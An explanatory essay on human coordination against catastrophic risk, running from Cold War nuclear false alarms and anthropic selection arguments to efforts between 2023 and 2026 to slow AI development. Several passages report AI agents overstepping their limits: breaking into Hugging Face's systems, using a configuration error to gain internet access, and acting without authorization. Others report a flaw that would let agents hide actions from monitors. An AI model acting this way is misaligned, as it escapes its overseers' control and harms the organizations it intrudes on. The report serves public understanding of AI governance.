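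The best-known story about the 1979 alarm is doubtful. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, William Odom, reporting 250 missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from waking the president when a third call canceled the alarm. Odom's notes, declassified decades later, raise questions about whether the calls happened as Brzezinski remembered, and Brzezinski may have confused two of several alarms. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes another alarm, in which Odom heard that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon and wondered how to spend his last four or five minutes.

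In the third case, on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the error. Petrov had no power to launch anything. If he had reported a real attack, senior commanders would still have had to believe him before launching, and they could have waited for the radars. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) nonetheless credits him with stopping a Soviet launch.

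They might not have waited, because relations were very bad. According to The World, an American government report concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". National Security Archive (2018) published documents indicating that senior Soviet officials feared, "to varying degrees", that a NATO exercise that autumn would be cover for a first strike. But the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the exercise never came close to starting a war.

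### Safeguards or luck

After the alarms of 1980, Brown warned Carter to expect more of them. He also said there was no chance that anyone would do anything irreversible, because people would check what the computers reported. The alarms partly supported his claim, since data from separate satellites and radars contradicted the computers' warnings within minutes, as the designers had intended. If three independent checks each miss a false alarm one time in twenty, all three will miss it only once in 8,000 alarms.

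The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that the checks are so independent. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he treated these events as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, fast-moving systems produce however careful their operators are. If the Soviet Union had happened to test missiles that morning, the satellites might have seemed to confirm the attack. During a crisis, every officer in the chain would have been readier to believe it. If each check then failed half the time, all three would miss one false alarm in eight. Sagan also thought blaming a cheap chip or the wrong tape kept officials from asking whether they had designed the system badly.

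Benoît Pelopidas, another political scientist, argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that officials and scholars overestimate how controllable nuclear crises are because they leave too little room for luck. One way to tell luck from safeguards is to ask whether anyone had arranged what prevented the disaster. In 1979 someone had, because the satellites were there to check the warning. On B-59 it was mostly luck, because Arkhipov could have sailed on any of the four submarines and nobody had planned for a blocked stairway. Petrov's case involved both. The Soviet military had deliberately put a person between the satellites and the leadership, but Petrov said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed a colleague would have raised the alarm.

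None of these cases is good evidence that the superpowers coordinated well. After the 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive reports that American officials sent a reply that one State Department adviser considered gratuitously insulting. Both governments wanted to prevent accidents, but each tried to do so mainly by watching its own equipment.

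### Reckless conduct and good outcomes

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris set out the two readings as a dialogue in *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020). He wanted to understand why some people who work on existential risk put the danger from AI at 40 to 80 percent and others at 1 to 10 percent. He noticed that the two groups also read the nuclear record differently.

The pessimist in the dialogue, who speaks for Shlegeris, cites examples of reckless conduct such as the Soviet "dead hand", a system that could transmit launch orders almost automatically if it lost contact with the country's leaders and detected nuclear explosions. The optimist distrusts such stories and judges by outcomes. The optimist points out that people in 1945 could have bet on how many nuclear weapons countries would use in anger over the next fifty years, and the answer turned out to be zero.

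Shlegeris concedes that he would have lost a bet that someone would use nuclear weapons, but says he would have won most of his other bets. He might have given non-use a 30 percent chance, and the same chance to each of various reckless acts that he thinks an optimist would have put at 5 percent. If the optimist had given non-use a 90 percent chance, then non-use favors the optimist's view by 3 to 1, but one reckless act favors the pessimist's view by 6 to 1, and two independent ones favor it by 36 to 1.

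This arithmetic is biased in the pessimist's favor, because the pessimist chose the acts after they had happened. A commenter pointed out that a yearly bet that governments would agree on nothing to reduce the risk would have won in many years but not all, and doubted that Shlegeris could have offered favorable odds on such bets and still profited. Reckless acts also tend to share causes, so two of them shouldn't count as independent evidence. The optimist's best reply is that only the bet about nuclear use was clearly connected to what everyone cares about.

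Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, mostly endorsed the optimist. He thinks that when disasters keep failing to happen, some unknown filter is probably making them unlikely. Near misses can support this. If ten of them had each carried an even chance of nuclear war, humanity would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping all ten. At a 10 percent chance each, the figure is 35 percent, and at 1 percent it is 90 percent. So the more near misses there have been, the less dangerous the typical one probably was.

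Shah applies his view mainly to accidents, which nearly everyone wants to prevent, and less to deliberate conflict. He also argues that pessimists need stronger evidence than they tend to offer. If someone starts with a 0.1 percent chance that an accident with a given technology will cause extinction, they need evidence that favors disaster by about 110 to 1 to reach 10 percent. To reach 90 percent, they need evidence of about 9,000 to 1, which a few alarming anecdotes don't provide.

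The unknown filter is a weak point, however. It might be good institutions or a widespread fear of dying, which would probably help with other dangers too. It might also be something peculiar to nuclear weapons, such as the half hour a long-range missile takes to arrive. Shah said he would change his mind substantially if COVID-19 turned out to have come from a biosecurity failure.

### What survivors can infer

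The filter might also be an illusion. Because of the selection effect, survivors will always find a record without extinction, however likely extinction was.

One commenter on Shlegeris's dialogue worked out how much this could matter, using illustrative numbers. The commenter started with equal odds that humans are or are not competent at handling dangerous technology.

| | If humans are competent | If they are not |
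|---|---|---|
| Everyone survives | 70% | 10% |
| 5% of people survive | 20% | 20% |
| Nobody survives | 10% | 70% |
| Average share of people left alive | 71% | 11% |

Everyone survived. Someone who ignores selection effects would say that competence made survival seven times as likely, so the chance that humans are competent is 7/8.

The self-sampling assumption gives a different answer. It tells people to reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. The commenter assumed a large but finite number of worlds in which the outcomes occur in the proportions above, and a reference class of people alive this year. If humans are competent, 70 of every 71 living people are in a world where everyone survived. If they aren't, 10 of every 11 are, because the worlds where everyone died contain nobody to count. The chance of finding oneself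 in a fully surviving world is then 98.6 percent or 90.9 percent, which is hardly a difference:

(70/71) / (70/71 + 10/11) ≈ 52 percent.

The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist. Competence leaves 71/11 times as many people alive, so the odds become

(71 : 11) × (70/71 : 10/11) = 70 : 10,

which is 87.5 percent again. The bonus for having more observers exactly cancels the selection effect.

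Even for someone who accepts self-sampling, the 52 percent answer depends on further assumptions. If there is only one world, and somebody in it must have survived, the chance that everyone survived is 7/9 with competence and 1/3 without it, which raises the answer to 70 percent. If the reference class in the original example also includes the roughly 110 billion people who lived earlier, the answer rises to about 87 percent. The commenter saw this dependence on the reference class as a reason to distrust the self-sampling assumption.

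The example also assumes that the worst outcome is total extinction. Shah pointed out that no man-made disaster has killed a tenth of humanity, and that such a disaster would have left plenty of people to notice it. If the bottom outcome in the table killed a tenth of people instead of everyone, even the commenter's version of self-sampling would give about 87 percent. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors too, so selection effects can't explain away much of the nuclear record. Another commenter reported that Anders Sandberg, who has studied these effects, put their effect on the estimated risk of nuclear war at less than a factor of two.

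Shah's claim about the past needs a qualification. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that European colonization of the Americas led to the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population by 1600, mostly from disease. Human actions have therefore had consequences on that scale, though these deaths provide little evidence about coordination because nobody at the time understood germs well enough to prevent them.

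### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied the same worry to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They argued that estimates based on past frequencies are systematically too low for disasters that can wipe out observers. They call the part of possible history that nobody could have lived to observe the anthropic shadow. The blog post *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* adds that the largest disaster people could have survived gets smaller toward the present, so the danger may seem to be shrinking when it isn't.

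In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Among periods that humanity survives, the share with an eruption is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11.

Survivors will therefore tend to find eruptions in about one period out of eleven, though the true chance is 5.5 times as high.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) accepts this calculation but rejects the conclusion that survivors should adjust their estimates upward, because they must also consider how unlikely they were to survive if eruptions were so common. Suppose they find one eruption in eleven periods and want to know whether the true chance per period is 1/2 or 1/11. Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Given that they survived, finding exactly one eruption is about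 4 times as likely if the chance is 1/2. The combined evidence favors 1/11 by about 72 to 1, so they should accept the rate in the historical record.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose existence never depended on volcanoes. She would estimate the risk from the observed frequency, as she would estimate the bias of a coin. A human has essentially the same evidence, and knowing that one is the human rather than the Martian doesn't seem to reveal anything about volcanoes. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument with a planet where catastrophes affect the color of the sky. Observers under a blue sky have probably had fewer catastrophes than average, but once they know their historical record, they learn nothing more about the risk from the color.

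These criticisms seem right to methodical Bayesians who match their beliefs to known chances, a practice Thomas finds more compelling than any theory about random observers. Someone who insists on self-sampling within a narrow reference class can still resist them, as the 52 percent answer shows.

Even without an anthropic shadow, the nuclear record is short. If the risk of nuclear war were 5 percent a year, the chance of eighty years without one would be under 2 percent, so the average risk was probably lower than that. But we can't tell how much lower from survival alone, for the same reason that fifty years without a nuclear war would be only slight evidence that a treaty had worked.

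### Why human ability seems close to what is needed

The computer scientist Wei Dai has asked why humans' ability to coordinate seems to be within a factor of ten of what AI safety requires. That ability could easily have been far too low or far more than enough, so the apparent closeness looks like a coincidence.

One proposed answer combines selection with the order in which dangers arrive. Suppose that each year brings a new risk, and that the ability needed to survive it follows a bell curve. A civilization whose ability is one standard deviation above the average requirement would almost certainly not survive eighty years. At two standard deviations it would have a 16 percent chance of surviving that long, and at three a 90 percent chance. The hardest of the eighty risks would typically require an ability about 2.4 standard deviations above average. A surviving civilization would therefore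 often have barely survived a few risks, and near misses suggest that humanity's ability isn't far above what the hardest risks so far have required.

This explains why past dangers might seem close to the limit, but the next one could be much harder. The bell curve is also an assumption, and there could instead be many easy risks and a few extremely difficult ones.

Another answer is that AI is a danger only to civilizations that can build it. People who couldn't cooperate at all would have no chip factories or research laboratories, so anyone facing the problem must already be fairly good at coordinating. But this minimum level of coordination may not be enough for restraint, because building chips rewards everyone involved, while restraint may require some of them to give up an advantage.

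Others reject the premise and think humanity needs much better coordination than it has. Coordination ability has no unit of measurement, so it is hard to say what "within a factor of ten" would mean. People may also pay most attention to problems that seem difficult but solvable, because they stop discussing the easy ones and give up on the hopeless ones. That would make human ability seem close to what is needed whether or not it is.

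## Attempts to slow or regulate AI development, 2023 to 2026

Wei Dai's question of whether humans can coordinate well enough to manage AI is still unanswered. Many researchers fear that companies will build systems much more capable than people and then lose control of them. The heads of several leading companies say they share this fear, but they are still competing to build such systems. Since 2023, people have tried to slow AI development through open letters, summits, company policies and talks between governments.

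### Promises from 2023 to early 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who started his own AI company the same year. No leading laboratory stopped. The institute wanted a pause that covered every key company and that outsiders could verify, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. But the letter gave companies no assurance that their rivals would stop too. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how companies would respond to an offer that came with inspections.

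In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed, but the declaration set no limits. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a tolerable level. Each company decided for itself what was tolerable and whether its models were safe enough.

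Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded to build AI more safely, promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It removed that promise in February 2026. Under its new policy, it wouldn't necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to bind itself while others pressed ahead.

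Anthropic's leaders had warned about the danger for years, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why the company dropped its promise. Competition explains it better. A company that stops alone gives up its position, and the world may be no safer if a less careful rival then takes the lead. The incentives were also the problem on a less charitable reading, in which the promise helped Anthropic recruit staff while it required no sacrifice, and the company dropped it once it might have to keep it.

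*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the blog Tech Trenches, is similarly scathing about a later pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same. It argues that the company will never have to keep this pledge because at least one rival will always refuse. That may be right, but a conditional promise is a reasonable opening move in an assurance game. If every leading company made one and could check on the others, all the promises would take effect together.

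### Pauses and proposals in late 2026

In July 2026 senior employees at several leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

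The same month, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI tightened its security. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

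These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money, so companies do sometimes slow down. But OpenAI acted after accidents had happened, and it decided for itself when to start again. No rival promised anything in return. Outsiders also had limited means of checking. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

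Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader arrangement on September 12. Under the proposal, as summarized in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its chip export controls. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the direction.

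American law made the second step risky. Companies that agree to hold back a product may be forming an illegal cartel. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei thought coordination on pace would need a waiver, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Six days after the proposal, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, which is what an assurance game calls for, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Even if the suit fails, lawyers will have a reason to advise against explicit agreements until the government permits them.

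On September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside evaluator and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines. A federal task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI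 Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models before training or using them, let government-approved testers examine them, and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The government could block models whose safety hadn't kept pace with their capabilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they follow the rules.

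David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this regulatory capture, since large companies can absorb compliance costs that small ones can't. The objection is weaker because Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier. But this limit also exempts smaller models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards.

Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is better evidence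 of foresight than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong.

Anthropic's delay is much weaker evidence that anyone can rely on such restraint. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. It still believes that something in the schedule moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk gives Anthropic a reason to report its actions truthfully, but doesn't oblige it to delay again.

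The delay may also have gained very little time. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Median delay to fully automated AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
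| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so the company can eventually train a better AI model than it would have in November. Lifland says the numbers are very uncertain, but they show why the length of a pause can be a poor guide to how much it slows progress.

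Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States can therefore act alone if a few extra months are enough, but a slowdown of many years would probably require an agreement with China.

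### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces nearly identical statements from both. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons in 2024.

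This was probably an easy promise to make, since neither government wants a machine to start a war. It would be hard to verify, because a human could approve whatever the machine recommended. The incident channel seems more useful because, like the hotline the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis, it can help both sides even if they distrust each other.

Neither measure limits what anyone builds. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries. At the summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. The two governments have started to cooperate on managing accidents, but not on slowing AI development.

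### Which commitments bind anyone

Most promises about AI development since 2023 have been voluntary. Some laws bind companies, but they mostly require disclosure and risk management.

| Commitment or law | Main requirement | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Don't build or deploy models with intolerable risks | Nobody |
| White House accord, 2026 | Controls, outside audits and board oversight | Nobody |
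| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 2026 | No research on more capable models during the wait | Anthropic |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Alert each other to serious incidents | Neither government |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish safety policies and report serious incidents | The state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

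The European Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market, which gives it more power than any signatory of the voluntary agreements. But it can't stop a company from training the same model elsewhere and using it internally. That matters because a company could lose control of a model before selling it to anyone, and because AI research inside companies might speed up progress most. Amodei's proposed law would cover training and internal use, but Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks after his first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

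### The argument that coordination is too hard

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky makes the best-known pessimistic case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He argues that a sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so people have to get its goals right on the first critical try. In his view, they can't simply decide not to build it, because computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expects that two years after the first organization can destroy the world this way, about five others will be able to. Even if all the powerful actors held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up, so restraint would only postpone the deadline for getting the goals right, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

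Yudkowsky concludes that somebody would have to use a powerful but safe AI for what he calls a pivotal act, a step drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He doesn't think anyone has a workable plan for this.

The claim that weaker actors will catch up has some support. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 in four years and about 25 in eight. An inspector can find a building full of chips much more easily than a few shelves of them. But this trend comes from research that a treaty could also restrict, and nobody knows whether it would continue for eight years.

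Postponing the deadline could also help a great deal. If researchers can learn to control powerful systems in twenty years, a delay of that length might be enough. Yudkowsky's argument that this would "only" postpone the deadline depends on how hard he thinks the technical problem is, which is a separate question from whether governments can cooperate.

Yudkowsky now campaigns for the kind of worldwide halt that his 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*, treated as out of reach. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international ban on building superhuman AI, with close monitoring of advanced chips. He isn't optimistic about a ban, but evidently thinks one is possible. So *AGI Ruin* is a better argument against relying on companies to restrain themselves than against the feasibility of a treaty that governments enforce.

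Another pessimistic argument is that even if people could eventually build adequate institutions, they can't do it in the few years available. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The EU AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. ChatGPT came out halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of system they had barely considered. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima.

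If dangerous AI is three years away and a reliable inspection system would take five years to build, the system would be two years late. The longer of Lifland's estimates for the waiting period is a delay of 3.5 to 5 months, which would close at most about a fifth of that gap. To gain the full two years, governments would need much stronger limits before they had the institutions to enforce them.

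Past cases suggest that five years may not be a fixed requirement. In 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the partial nuclear test ban in about ten days, after years of arguing about test bans. During COVID-19, governments changed laws and spent enormous sums within weeks. Institutions can move quickly when leaders are frightened and somebody has already worked out the details. Detailed proposals for AI law may therefore be useful even if no legislature will pass them this year. But an event frightening enough to produce a law could also be one that people can't recover from.

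### The argument that slowing down is possible

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without examining the idea. She observed that societies routinely hold back potentially valuable technologies, including human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and much medical research. Genetic engineering of humans could make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country has pursued it, and the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

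These examples show that technological competition can sometimes be resisted, but most of these technologies were easier to restrain than AI. Many people find human cloning repugnant, and nobody was earning billions of dollars from it. Both high costs and fear held back nuclear power in many countries. AI brings in money immediately and may have great military value.

Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains an advantage, but if the AI is likely to kill its makers too, hurrying to build it can be against their interests. The invented numbers below illustrate how much depends on what companies believe.

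Suppose two companies each value safely building the first powerful AI at 100, their rival safely building it at 60, and a disaster at 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 5 percent. If only one races, it is sure to win, but the chance of disaster is 30 percent. If both race, the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
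|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 76 | 42 |
| Company races | 70 | 48 |

This is an assurance game because each company does best by being careful if the other is careful and racing if the other races. Suppose instead that both companies believe racing is less dangerous than this, with a 10 percent chance of disaster if one races and 15 percent if both do. Racing against a careful rival is then worth 90, and racing against another racer is worth 68 instead of 54. Each company now does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The same technology can therefore create an assurance game for people who are very worried about it and a social dilemma for people who are only fairly worried.

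This fits the behavior of the most worried companies, which have made conditional promises and asked governments to restrain everyone. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to Ya Libnan. But companies may also ask for rules they don't expect to get. Even if all the leading companies sincerely wanted limits, the example suggests that one confident rival could start a race.

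Grace also stressed that slowing down doesn't always require a global agreement. Researchers can decline to work on dangerous projects, and countries can pass safety laws for their own reasons. Such steps can be useful when there are few leading actors, as there are now. Six companies signed the White House accord, and only a handful of others are close to the frontier. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Governments that controlled these suppliers could limit large training runs or check how much computing power each country has, somewhat as satellites let the superpowers count missile launchers.

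American export controls show that governments can use the chip industry's concentration as leverage, though so far the United States has done so mainly to stay ahead. The controls may also be weakening that leverage. Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own, and he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne). If China succeeds, a treaty that relies on today's suppliers would be much harder to enforce. The industry's concentration is therefore a good argument that coordination has been feasible so far, but a weaker argument that it will remain feasible.

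### Using AI to strengthen institutions

Some researchers hope that AI will help institutions improve fast enough. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggest speeding up applications that help people forecast, negotiate and keep agreements, so that they arrive before the most dangerous capabilities. The order can matter even if AI progress doesn't slow overall, because a useful negotiating tool may need less capability than an AI that can take over a research laboratory.

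Verifying agreements may be the most valuable use of AI in coordination. In 1946 the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would reveal where to bomb, and a company or government today would fear that inspectors might steal its methods. An AI inspector could in principle examine secret records inside a sealed facility, report only whether they showed a violation, and then be erased. Both sides might then accept a treaty that they would reject with human inspectors.

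Both sides would still have to trust the inspector. Inspection software can hide a way to cheat, as the Underhanded C Contest showed, and nobody can yet read a large AI system's intentions from its internal workings. The incidents at OpenAI are also discouraging, since a system that gets around its own restrictions would make a poor inspector. Simpler tools that only count chips or measure their power use would provide less information, but people could check them more thoroughly.

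Better forecasts and negotiating tools leave the incentives to race unchanged. Governments also have to adopt the tools, and using AI to draft a treaty faster doesn't speed up its ratification. Companies can adopt them faster than governments can. Under Anthropic's experiment, new models that the company considers safe for internal use can do safety and security research during the 14-day wait, so they are used for protection slightly before they are used in ways that speed up the race.

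### Whether it is already too late

The series *Have we already lost?* (2026) gives the view of someone who helped write the original proposal for company safety policies. Writing in April 2026, before most of the year's events, the author considered whether disaster had become both likely and outside the AI safety community's control. The author concluded that it had not, but had become more pessimistic since 2024. The posts are quick reflections, not a systematic study, so they are most useful as a set of reasons to compare with later events.

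The first reason for pessimism was that voluntary commitments seemed unlikely to hold. The author had hoped that companies would stop when tests revealed dangerous capabilities and continue otherwise. Instead, most companies wrote looser policies than Anthropic's, and then Anthropic loosened its own. This pessimism now looks slightly excessive, since both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training in the following months. But they chose the terms themselves, so the doubt about voluntary commitments remains justified.

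The author also thought the US administration was hostile to AI safety and had made international cooperation less likely by antagonizing allies. The accord and the dialogue with China show more interest in AI safety than the author described, though Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that binding rules remain unlikely. The author worried too that so many safety researchers had gone to Anthropic that its mistakes or profit motive could distort the whole field. The company's stock market listing in November gives more people a financial interest in it moving quickly.

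*Have we already lost?* gives some reasons for hope. It says that almost nobody working in AI wants to die, that the American public distrusts the technology, if mostly because of jobs and electricity, and that European governments might act independently. The July statement supports the first point, as does a report, also mentioned by Ya Libnan, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. The clearest sign of independent European action so far is British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, which Hassabis endorsed.

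Another argument for optimism, made in April, was that models were still bad at acting covertly and that nobody had seen them deliberately sabotage a laboratory's work. That argument has since weakened. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. These incidents show that companies couldn't reliably contain their models, though not that the models had a lasting goal of escaping human control.

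The author had also predicted that concrete dangers would persuade people more easily than abstract arguments, and the same incidents support this. They preceded the industry's boldest public calls for restraint and directly prompted OpenAI's pauses. This offers some encouragement to anyone who hopes that small accidents will lead to better institutions, although by early December the accidents had not led to a new federal law.
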